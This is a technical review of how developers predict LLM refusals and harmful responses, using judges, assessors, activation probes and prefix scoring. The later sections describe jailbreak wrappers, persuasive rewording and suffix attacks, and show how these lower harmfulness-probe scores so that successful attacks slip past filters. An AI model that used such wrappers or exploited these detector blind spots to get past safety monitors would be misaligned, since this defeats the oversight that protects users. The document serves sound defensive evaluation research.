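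Random noise in the labels harms training less than testing. A classifier trained on single yes-or-no outcomes still learns to estimate p, because the cross-entropy loss pulls its scores towards the share of positives. A developer who can collect 20,000 responses may therefore do better to label 20,000 instructions once each than 1,000 instructions twenty times each. If the test set uses single outcomes, the measured error again includes the Bayes error.

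### Disagreement between judges

People disagree about whether a response is harmful. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two judge models marked a sample of 80 reasoning traces and final responses. On the final responses, pairs of people agreed 84.3% of the time, and a judge model and a person agreed 86.7% of the time. The sample is too small for the difference to mean much. No judge can agree with everyone when pairs of people disagree on about one response in six.

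Two judge models can differ by a similar amount. Larsen's two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, applied the same rules and agreed on 89.1% of responses. Most of the responses were refusals, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Larsen reports a kappa of 0.62, which implies a chance agreement of about 71%. The results also depended on the judge. With the first judge, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate was 83.1%, and 32% of requests changed category at least once. With the second, those figures were 79.3% and 27.3%. The amount of disagreement also varies, as the title of *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) indicates.

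Jailbreaks produce much larger disagreements between judging methods, because they often lead to odd responses that are neither refusals nor useful answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 requests each and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second method uses a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses, and the third has a Qwen3 model rate how specific and convincing the response is. For requests translated into less widely used languages, the success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the preference classifier and 2.7% with the Qwen3 ratings.

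Keyword matching was clearly wrong about many of these. In 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The three procedures also chose among several responses in different ways, so the judges may not account for the whole difference. No model-based judge was consistently stricter. For one method that uses fictional framing, the trained classifier counted 0 successes out of 150, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and that finding out requires independent labels for individual responses.

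*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and metrics on whether they ranked harmful responses above harmless ones. For each harmful request, its dataset contains one harmful reference answer, four other harmful responses, and eight harmless ones that were safe, irrelevant or useless. The best judge or metric scored 0.823 out of 1. Judge models tended to overrate responses that agree to help but contain nothing usable, even when instructed to treat such responses as harmless. ROUGE and METEOR, two old measures of word overlap with a reference text, did better than the judge models, but they need a harmful reference answer for every request, which a developer labelling new instructions rarely has.

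More sampling doesn't remove a judge's errors. If the judge catches a share r of the harmful responses and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate settles at

p·r + (1 − p)·f.

With p = 0.10, r = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the result is 0.135, and a third of the positive marks are false. The at-least-once rule makes this worse. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as positive and its errors are independent, an instruction that never works has a 63% chance of counting as a success after 100 responses.

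Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and sampled 100 responses to each. In their main benchmark, neither keyword matching nor the Qwen3 judge had counted any of these plain requests as a success. After 100 responses, keyword matching counted all 50 as successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 25. The repeated attempts probably did produce some real failures, but the responses also included incoherent and unrelated text, and the number of failures depends on which judge is right.

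A classifier trained on such labels learns the judge's errors along with the model's behaviour. It would learn that translated requests nearly always succeed if trained on the keyword labels, and that they nearly always fail if trained on the Qwen3 labels. In both cases it could score well if the same judge also labelled the test set. High accuracy is therefore evidence that a classifier predicts the model's behaviour only to the extent that the judge's labels are correct.

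### Predicting ChatGPT's refusals from the question

Reuter and Schulze (2023) built an early classifier of this kind for ChatGPT in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. It predicted whether ChatGPT would refuse a prompt, and they did not check whether the answers ChatGPT gave were harmful.

They first labelled 1,706 responses by hand. Of these, 985 were to questions from the website Quora, 700 were to prompts that combined the names of American political figures with eight template sentences, and 21 were to prompts based on a newspaper article about ChatGPT's alleged bias. The Quora questions came from a public dataset that marks some questions as "insincere", meaning that the asker wanted to shock, offend or state an opinion.

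Reuter and Schulze expected to sort ChatGPT's responses into refusals and compliance, but found a continuum. They identified eight types of response, set aside 15 responses that were incoherent or only asked for more information, and merged the other six types into two labels. They counted 1,060 responses as compliance and 646 as refusals. Only 346 of the refusals were outright rejections, so nearly half of the refusals depend on where Reuter and Schulze drew the line. In 215 of the others, ChatGPT answered a related, more acceptable question, and in 61 it disputed something the prompt took for granted. In 21 it disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway, and in 3 it urged the user to consider ethics or safety.

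Next, they trained BERT, an encoder from Google, to recognise refusals by reading ChatGPT's responses, which it did with 96.5% accuracy. They sent ChatGPT another 10,000 Quora questions and used this classifier to label the responses. Finally, they trained a second BERT classifier on those questions and labels, without the responses, and tested it on the 985 questions they had labelled by hand. It was 75.9% accurate. Two simpler models that use only words and short phrases, logistic regression and a random forest, reached 73.9% and 72.2%.

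A classifier that always predicted compliance would be right about 70% of the time, because ChatGPT complied with 93% of the 400 sincere questions in the sample and 53% of the 600 insincere ones. BERT's accuracy was six points higher. Knowing whether a question was insincere would not improve on always predicting compliance, because ChatGPT complied with most questions of both kinds.

The gap between 96% and 76% shows that ChatGPT's response indicated the outcome far more clearly than the question did. This is expected, since the response classifier was identifying an outcome that had already happened, and refusals contain phrases such as "sorry" and "AI language model". The gap is wider when measured against the baselines. Always guessing compliance would be wrong for 38% of all hand-labelled responses, and the response classifier cut this to 3.5%. The question classifier only cut the error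 from a baseline of about 30% to 24%.

But a better classifier might predict refusal from the question with more than 76% accuracy. The 96.5% isn't directly comparable, because its test material also included the political prompts. Many of those ask for poems, which makes a refusal easy to spot. The question classifier also learned from only 10,000 examples, some of them mislabelled, and used a small encoder from before ChatGPT. Random sampling also limits accuracy, but Reuter and Schulze doubted that they had reached that limit. They suggested using several human labellers and sending each question several times, so that a classifier could learn the probability of refusal.

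The question classifiers picked up fairly superficial features. In the logistic regression, the strongest signs of refusal included plural names of groups, such as "girls" and "muslims", the name "trump", and insults such as "stupid". Questions that began with "what are" tended to get an answer. Changing a single word could reverse the outcome. For example, ChatGPT told a joke about men but refused to tell one about women. The authors expected BERT to handle such cases better because it represents the meanings of words, but it beat logistic regression by only two points, or about 20 questions.

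A more recent alternative is to ask the target model itself. Gondil had four models predict whether they would refuse a request and then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Llama's problem was its threshold more than its ranking, because it distinguished the requests it would refuse about as well as the Claude models did but predicted refusal far too often.

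These accuracies are much higher than 76%, but the requests were easier. They spanned five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with twice as many at the middle level as at each of the others. The refusal rate was 0.3% at the middle level and 57% at the fourth. If the models answered nearly everything below the middle level and refused nearly everything at the fifth, a rule that predicts refusal only for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. Much of this accuracy could therefore come from recognising how harmful a request looks. On requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, accuracy was only 56% to 79%.

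The definition of refusal mattered as much as it had for ChatGPT. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request and help with another. Accuracy dropped to 56.8% for GPT-5.2 but stayed at 79.7% for Llama, which rarely gives partial refusals.

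### Assessors

Researchers outside safety have studied the same prediction problem using models they call "assessors". An assessor is separate from the target model, usually much smaller, and estimates whether the target will succeed on a particular input. It is trained on evaluation records, each containing a description of the target model, an input and a score. An operator can then reject inputs on which the target would probably fail, without running the target.

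Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, tried this on reformatting data, such as converting dates to a standard form. They had results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models, with zero to ten worked examples in the prompt. Their assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on the answer. Rather than reading the text as language, it used 54 yes-or-no features of each string, such as whether it contains a dot or starts with a digit. It also used facts about the target model, such as its size. They kept all results for a given task item, across models and numbers of examples, in either the training set or the test set, so that the assessor couldn't learn from other models' results on the items it was tested on.

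The assessor's AUROC for the GPT-3 models was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence in its answers, which is only available after running the model. Zhou and colleagues then rejected every input to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 inputs. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, or 46% of all its failures, which is the source of the claim that an assessor can reject almost half of a model's failures in advance. The rule also rejected 226 correct answers, less than 2% of the total.

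The assessor's probabilities were also too low for the rejected inputs. If the probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 54 of the 5,340 inputs would have succeeded, but 226 did. An operator who only wants to skip inputs that will probably fail can tolerate this error. It would matter more if the rare event were a harmful response, because the assessor would have understated the risk by a factor of at least four among the inputs it rated safest.

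Data reformatting was a favourable case for prediction. An answer counted as right only if it matched the target string exactly, so scoring needed no judge, and the researchers ran the models at temperature 0. Success also depended heavily on information available to the assessor, such as the number of worked examples. The largest GPT-3 model got 56% right with one example and nearly 90% with ten.

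Assessors do much worse on harder material. Pacchiardi and colleagues used records from 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult exam-style questions. They turned each question into numbers in four ways, from counts of short word sequences to OpenAI's text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). For each version they trained three simple classifiers per language model, or 492 assessors in all. Most were slightly better or worse than chance, and only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7. They also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these did worse than the simple classifiers.

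A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a model and its assessor are useful together, and even a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard therefore scores the pair with an accuracy–rejection curve. The assessor ranks the questions by predicted success, the operator rejects those at the bottom, and the curve shows the model's accuracy on the rest as the rejected share grows. The curve also shows the largest share of questions the operator can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen tolerance. The best pairs did well at a tolerance of 20%, which isn't difficult when the best model already answers 75% of questions correctly. At 10% the accepted share dropped sharply, and at tolerances below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor.

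Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 tasks that the assessors had not seen in training. The results were weaker, and the best-performing pairs were different from those on MMLU-Pro.

PredictaBoard measures whether answers are correct, but it says the same method would work with safety scores, where an error would be a harmful response. The tolerance would have to be much stricter, because at the 3.6% base rate from the first section, a target model would meet a 5% tolerance without an assessor. An assessor would only be worth having at a tolerance of 1% or less. PredictaBoard's target models made errors far more often than that base rate, so its assessors' failure at strict tolerances doesn't show how well they would do on safety.

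Larsen has one small result on safety data, from an analysis he calls exploratory. A logistic regression on eight surface features of a request, such as its length and the number of sensitive words, predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would respond to it inconsistently, with an AUROC of 0.73. The model tended to respond more consistently to requests with obviously dangerous words, probably because it refuses them firmly. Its responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those requests.

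Predicting which of two instructions has the higher success rate is easier than predicting either rate, because only the order has to be right. In one 2025 experiment, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters picked the instruction with the higher success rate in 69% to 79% of pairs on unseen questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Noisy labels limit this accuracy too. If two instructions have true rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a developer measures each from 20 responses, the measured rates will be in the wrong order about 7% of the time and tied about 5% of the time. Wrong orders and ties are more common when the true rates are closer.

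### Labels expire when the model changes

An outcome label describes how one version of a model behaved, so it can become wrong when the model is updated, whereas a harmfulness label stays valid until the policy behind it changes. Larsen gave the same 876 requests to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 81.3% of the time and Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5%. At least 11% of the labels would therefore differ between the two models, and more if the newer model complied with some requests that the older one refused. A classifier trained on the older model's behaviour would predict too many harmful answers from the newer one.

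Changes of this size are easy to detect. A developer who reran 200 of the requests on both models would see a difference of more than three standard errors. Smaller changes are harder to notice, and they may affect the instructions that matter. When a developer fixes a known jailbreak, the average refusal rate on ordinary requests may hardly change, but every positive label for that jailbreak becomes wrong. The classifier then raises false alarms about attacks that no longer work. The old labels also don't reflect any new weakness the update introduces.

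Operators can't always avoid this by staying with an old version. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, note that providers such as OpenAI retire old versions as they release new ones, which forces developers to switch. An assessor built for one version then needs new evaluation results, and developers have to repeat the work of collecting them with every release.

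Their paper offers a way to update an assessor with less testing. They train a single assessor on the results of many earlier models, and represent each model by its successes and failures on a small reference set of inputs. A developer then only needs to run a new model on the reference set. On inputs similar to the training data, this worked about as well as assessors trained on a full set of results for each model. Choosing the reference inputs at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried. On unfamiliar kinds of input, all the assessors predicted much less accurately.

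The tests covered reasoning and knowledge tasks, and the method may work less well for safety updates. A better model tends to improve on many questions at once, so its answers to a small sample are a good guide to the rest. But a fix for one type of jailbreak can leave everything else unchanged, and if the reference set has no example of that type, the assessor can't detect the change.

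## Probes that read the target model's internal state

A probe reads activations that the target model already computes before it writes its first word, so probing adds very little computation. As with text classifiers, probes trained on harmfulness labels estimate H(x), and those trained on outcome labels estimate p_m(x).

### From activations to a score

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer computes 4,096 activations for every token. A token's activations can reflect the tokens before it but not those after it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole instruction. Most probes therefore read the last token's activations.

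The simplest probe is a logistic regression. If h is the last token's list at some layer, the score is

s(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The developer fits w and b by minimising the same cross-entropy loss as for a text classifier and leaves the target unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4,097 parameters. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

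A linear probe gives each feature a fixed weight, so it can't represent how a fictional framing might make a model more likely to answer one kind of request and less likely to answer another. A multilayer probe can represent this interaction because it first passes h through a small neural network. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used a network with a single hidden layer of eight units, or about 33,000 parameters for Llama 3.1 8B.

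An attention-based probe reads every token and learns which ones to weight heavily. In its basic form, it computes

Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ),

where hⱼ is the list for token j. The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much that score counts. The obvious alternative, a plain average over tokens, works badly on long inputs. A harmful passage of 20 tokens in a document of 10,000 contributes only 0.2% of the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on mostly short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attention probes flagged too many harmless long inputs, so they replaced the weighted average with the score of the single highest-scoring token. They also found that the same non-linear design gave noticeably different results depending on its random starting values,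 and they recommend training many copies and keeping the best.

A developer also has to choose a layer. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of the model, and Kirch and colleagues averaged the lists from all layers. Lugoloobi and colleagues used cross-validation to choose both the layer and the token for their mathematics probes. Chat models wrap the user's text in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark the start of the model's turn, so "the last token" can mean the last token of the instruction or of the template.

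### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B and found that the two positions carry different information. At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless instructions that it answered. Because harmfulness and refusal coincide in both groups, these averages can't show which of the two the model represents at that position. They therefore also checked harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

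At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness. At the last token of the template, they fell on the side that matched the model's behaviour. A harmless question that the model wrongly refused looked harmless at the first position and "refused" at the second. The directions that separate the groups at the two positions were also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

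Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a classifier called Latent Guard. At each layer l, it compares the activations at the end of the instruction with the two averages:

sₗ(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless).

It averages sₗ over all layers and flags the instruction if the result is above zero. At each layer, this is a linear probe on activations scaled to equal length. The probe's weights come directly from averages over examples, so it needs no gradient descent. One hundred harmful and one hundred harmless examples were enough.

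The table shows the percentage of cases that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3. The first three columns contain jailbreaks that worked on the model in question. They used automatically optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording, or ready-made templates.

| Target model | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Plain harmful requests it answered | Harmless requests it refused |
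|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 / 100 | 41.6 / 0 | 100 / 76.0 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 100 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 / 99.2 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 78.5 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 / 97.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three, most clearly on the templates that worked against Qwen2. Its advantage was largest on persuasive rewording, but even there it missed between a quarter and more than half of the jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that persuasive rewording can lower the harmfulness signal itself. Suffixes and templates, they say, mainly weaken the refusal signal and often leave the harmfulness signal intact, so a probe at the end of the instruction can still detect those attacks.

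Each column of the table contains only harmful or only harmless cases, and the harmless ones are unusual because the model had refused them. The table therefore doesn't show how many ordinary prompts Latent Guard would flag. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at zero without tuning it, and acknowledge that another value may work better. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some of the "answered" requests may have received a useless reply.

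### How the harmfulness signal changes across layers

Latent Guard averages over layers, which discards the order in which the signal develops. Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier, HERALD, uses this order. Like Latent Guard, it relies on harmfulness labels, but it reads the last token of the input.

For each layer, HERALD first finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. The difference between the two group averages would be a simple choice, but prompts in the same group also differ in length, wording and style. HERALD corrects for this variation with linear discriminant analysis, which sets the direction to

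vₗ ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless),

where S measures how the activations vary within the groups. Features that vary a lot among prompts with the same label then count for less. The correction raised F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points over the plain difference.

HERALD then computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and this direction at every layer, which gives 32 values for Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful prompts, the values typically start near zero, begin to rise at about the eighth layer and reach 0.4 or more by the end, while for harmless prompts they stay flat or fluctuate. Seven features summarise the values: the final value, the mean, the total rise, the roughness, the share of steps between layers that go up, the first layer at which the value passes a threshold, and the value at that layer. For example, if a five-layer model gave 0, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, the total rise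 would be 0.40 and the share of upward steps would be three out of four. A network with 288 parameters turns the seven features into a score.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested HERALD on eight benchmarks with four target models. Its average F1 ranged from 84.7 with Qwen3 8B to 89.3 with OLMo2 7B, and it beat two other activation-based methods on every model. They present it as better overall than four unnamed guards and list the best guard's average as 87.8, but the eight scores they give for that guard average 90.3, which is higher than HERALD's average. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, HERALD beat all the guards only with OLMo2, scoring 98.4 against the best guard's 96.9, although they write that it did so with every target model. With the other three models, it scored 92.1 to 95.8, below two of the guards. On OpenAI Moderation, it trailed the best guard by at least 8 points.

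The shape of HERALD's curve improves detection only slightly over using its final value alone. With OLMo2, using only the final layer's value lowered the average F1 by 1.5 points, to 87.8, and the difference on WildJailbreak was 2.1 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt think the shape helps with jailbreaks because their intent becomes clear gradually. But that happens over successive words, and HERALD's curve tracks successive layers at a single word. Jailbreaks also passed the threshold earlier than any other category, at about layer 7 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with layer 14 for plain harmful requests. This could mean that their wording is easy to recognise.

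In a control experiment, Mohammad and Bayazıt read the first token instead of the last, and the average F1 was still between 79 and 82. This is hard to explain, because the first token's activations contain no information about the words that follow it. Either the opening word is surprisingly informative in these benchmarks, or the experiment has an error.

HERALD flagged less than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven datasets. It flagged none in the two datasets of mathematics and code. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it flagged between 3% and 6%, depending on the target model.

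### What a harmfulness probe may learn instead

Activations also encode wording and format, and a probe will use these if they predict the label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions or questions. Their probes read the last token's activations at the last layer and were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. So high accuracy on such datasets doesn't show that a probe has found a representation of harm.

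They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests so that each kept its sentence structure but asked for something harmless. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change the sentence structure too, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets tested. The probes had evidently learned to detect a way of phrasing requests. The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain dangerous-sounding words.

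The training data probably explain much of this. A list of harmful requests and a general instruction dataset differ in style as well as in harm, so a probe trained to separate them can learn either difference. HERALD, trained on a collection that includes harmless prompts written to look like attacks, had an XSTest F1 of 91 to 96. Probes that use the target's activations therefore still need hard negatives, as text classifiers do.

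In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used tensor decomposition, a method for finding shared patterns in large arrays, to reduce the activations of each jailbreak or harmless prompt to a few numbers, then trained classifiers on them. The two kinds of prompt separated clearly, and the patterns were similar across models, including base models. Because base models have had no training to refuse, the separation can't depend on a refusal mechanism. This is another reason for caution, because the separation shows only that language models represent a difference between the prompts, not whether a jailbreak will work.

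### Probes trained on jailbreak success

Kirch and colleagues trained probes on whether the model's response was harmful. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to five open-weight models. They report 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 times 300, possibly because they also counted the plain requests. A judge model from the HarmBench benchmark marked each response as harmful or not. It counted a response as harmful if it fulfilled the request, even with added warnings, but not if it was vague or incoherent.

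Most attacks failed, so Kirch and colleagues balanced the data for each model to contain equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. They trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%, with every attack method in both parts. The probes read the last token's activations, averaged over all layers.

| Target model | Median success rate of the attacks | Success rate of the best attack | Probe accuracy |
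|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | above 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | above 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | above 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | at least 70% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the activations contain information about whether an attack will succeed. All the prompts ask for something harmful, so a probe can't get this result by recognising harm. Linear probes did almost as well as non-linear ones. When Kirch and colleagues trained probes on single layers, accuracy was slightly higher in deeper layers. A probe trained on one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, and non-linear probes worked on more distant layers than linear ones did.

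Because most attacks fail, the probes would be less reliable as alarms than these accuracies suggest. Suppose a probe catches 80% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 20% of failed ones. If 4% of attacks succeed, which is the typical method's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, only about 14% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

The random split also makes prediction easier. Some methods work far more often than others, especially against Ministral, where the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time and the typical one 26%. A probe could score well by learning each method's success rate and identifying which one was used. Each request also appears in up to 35 versions, so the training data usually includes other versions of a test request.

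Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes worked on new attack methods. For each of the ten most successful attacks, they trained a set of probes without examples of that attack, then tested the probes on it. Accuracy on the left-out attack was often below chance. It typically averaged under 70%, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. The exception was Ministral, where probes of every type transferred better. Kirch and colleagues say this model had no explicit safety training.

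A probe that has learned nothing useful about the new attack should score about 50% on balanced data. A score well below 50% suggests the probe relies on a feature associated with success in the known attacks but with failure in the new one. Smaller shortfalls may be noise, because the test sets can be small. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack worked on only about 42 of 300 requests, so a balanced test set would have about 84 prompts, and an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.

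Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, though they note that a universal feature could exist but be too complex for their probes to detect. Luo and colleagues trained a similar probe to predict jailbreak success, and it generalized better to unseen attacks. When they left one of five families of template-based jailbreaks out of training, the probe's AUROC on that family was 0.875, compared with 0.930 on known families.

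The labels depend on a single judge, which can be wrong. Kirch and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge with another, StrongREJECT, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between their success rates for whole sets of prompts. The judges could agree well on which attacks work best and still disagree about many of the individual responses used to train the probes.

### Scoring possible opening words

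The target's activations also determine how likely it is to begin its response with any given words. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities instead of a trained probe. It compares the probabilities of openings typical of a refusal, such as an apology, with those of openings typical of agreement. It calculates each probability by appending the opening to the instruction, so the target never has to write a response.

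For each opening, the method takes the logarithm of every token's probability, given the instruction and the earlier tokens, and averages these over the opening. Averaging keeps long openings from looking unlikely merely because they are long. With ℓ_refuse(x) as the mean over all refusal openings and ℓ_agree(x) as the mean over all agreement openings, the score is

s(x) = ℓ_refuse(x) − ℓ_agree(x).

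If the two means are −0.5 and −2.0, the score is 1.5, so refusal tokens are on average about 4.5 times as probable as agreement tokens. An operator flags instructions that score above a chosen threshold.

The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of openings. With handwritten ones, it ranged from 0.912 for Qwen2.5 72B down to 0.299 for Qwen3 8B, far below chance. A reasoning model such as Qwen3 may not begin its output with either kind of phrase. Yang and colleagues therefore search for openings automatically. They start with a few dozen prompts labelled harmful or harmless and extend candidate openings one token at a time, keeping those whose average log-probability differs most between the two groups. This raised the AUROC from 0.299 to 0.840 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.685 to 0.871 for Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed it for Qwen2.5 72B.

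Prefix Probing's average F1 across five benchmarks with harmfulness labels was between 78.6 and 86.1 for eight target models. Yang and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the prompts were harmful. Prefix Probing scored higher than direct questioning for three models, so direct questioning isn't the upper limit they treated it as. For Qwen3 32B, Prefix Probing scored 7 points lower.

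Prefix Probing's best score, 86.1 with Qwen2.5 72B, is slightly higher than the 85.6 of the best guards, WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. But Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which does poorly on OpenAI Moderation. They also compared the guards with only the three highest-scoring of their eight target models. On WildGuardTest, which they use to test robustness to attacks, Prefix Probing scored 81 to 82 with these three models, while the two guards scored 89 to 90.

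Prefix Probing detects harm only indirectly, through the target's tendency to refuse. This tendency corresponds to the signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the template. If a jailbreak works by making a refusal less likely, it should also lower the Prefix Probing score, even when the target still represents the request as harmful. A probe trained on whether attacks succeed can learn whatever distinguishes the attacks that work, but it needs examples of them. Yang and colleagues measured only how well their score agrees with harmfulness labels, so it is unclear how well the score predicts what the target will do.

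### Access and retraining

Probes require the target model's activations. Anyone can obtain these from an open-weight model, but only the developer or a partner with special access can obtain them from a closed one. Google DeepMind, for example, has probed its own Gemini model, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini products. A company that uses a closed model through an ordinary API would have to use a text classifier instead. Prefix Probing requires only the model's probabilities for words that the operator supplies, but the API has to return them.

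A trained probe also works only on the model it was trained for. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.2 3B both have 28 layers and lists of 3,072 numbers, so a probe for one would accept input from the other, but its output would be meaningless because the same position in the list represents different things in the two models. Prefix Probing's openings transfer somewhat better because they are ordinary text. They mostly worked when Yang and colleagues moved them from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, but not between conversational and reasoning models.

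| Method | What it needs from the target | Labelled data | Work for a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations at every layer | 200 prompts with harmfulness labels | Rerun the prompts and recompute the averages |
| HERALD | Activations at every layer | About 1,000 prompts per class for most of its accuracy | Rerun the prompts and refit the directions and classifier |
| Success probes of Kirch and colleagues | Activations at every layer, and full responses for training | Outcome labels from thousands of attempts | Generate and judge new responses, then retrain |
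| Prefix Probing | Probabilities of chosen words | A few dozen prompts with harmfulness labels | Search for new openings |

A developer who wants to refit a harmfulness probe to a new model only has to run the old prompts through that model once, without generating responses. A success probe also needs outcome labels, which are hardest to collect when the new model is well defended. The typical attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked 2% of the time, so a developer would need about 50 attempts for each successful example.

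## Why a harmfulness score can miss the jailbreaks that succeed

Developers usually test a harmfulness score by checking how well it separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. A score can do well on this test and still miss the jailbreaks that work. Suppose 27 of 100 harmful instructions would succeed against a model, and a filter catches 35 of the 100. Its recall on harmful instructions would be 35% whether it stopped all 27 or none of them.

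In August 2026, Luo and colleagues scored harmful instructions, ran them on real models, and checked whether the instructions that succeeded had higher scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, their main target, the successful instructions mostly had lower scores.

### Design of the audit

The audit uses the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench. Each request appears once plain and once inside a wrapper, a fixed text that gives the model a reason to comply. There are five wrappers: a fictional role, a claim of authority, a simulated assistant without safeguards, a compliant opening for the model to continue, and a research pretext. Each wrapper is used with 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, so detecting a wrapper doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model answered under greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3 judged the responses.

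The score measures attention. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads, small components that compute how much weight each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. A token's weights add up to 1 in each head. Older attention-based detectors read these weights at places that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper changes the place of measurement along with the content. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues insert three artificial tokens at a fixed place in the system prompt. For each head, they measure

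z(x) = A₁ + A₂ + A₃,

where Aⱼ is the weight that the last token of the input gives to artificial token j. A set of decision trees turns the values from 20 heads into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on harmfulness labels for 2,000 prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, and then left it unchanged. The target model answered the prompts without the artificial tokens, so these could not affect the outcomes.

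### Successful attacks had lower scores

Wrapping raised the number of harmful responses from 5 to 27 out of 100. It also made the harmful requests look safer. The reported effects imply that their average harmfulness score fell by about 0.22, while that of harmless requests rose by about 0.03. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, still well above chance.

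Among the wrapped harmful requests, the score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). This means the successful attack had the higher score in only about 22% of the 1,971 pairs of a success and a failure. A filter that blocks high scores would therefore tend to block failed attacks more often than successful ones.

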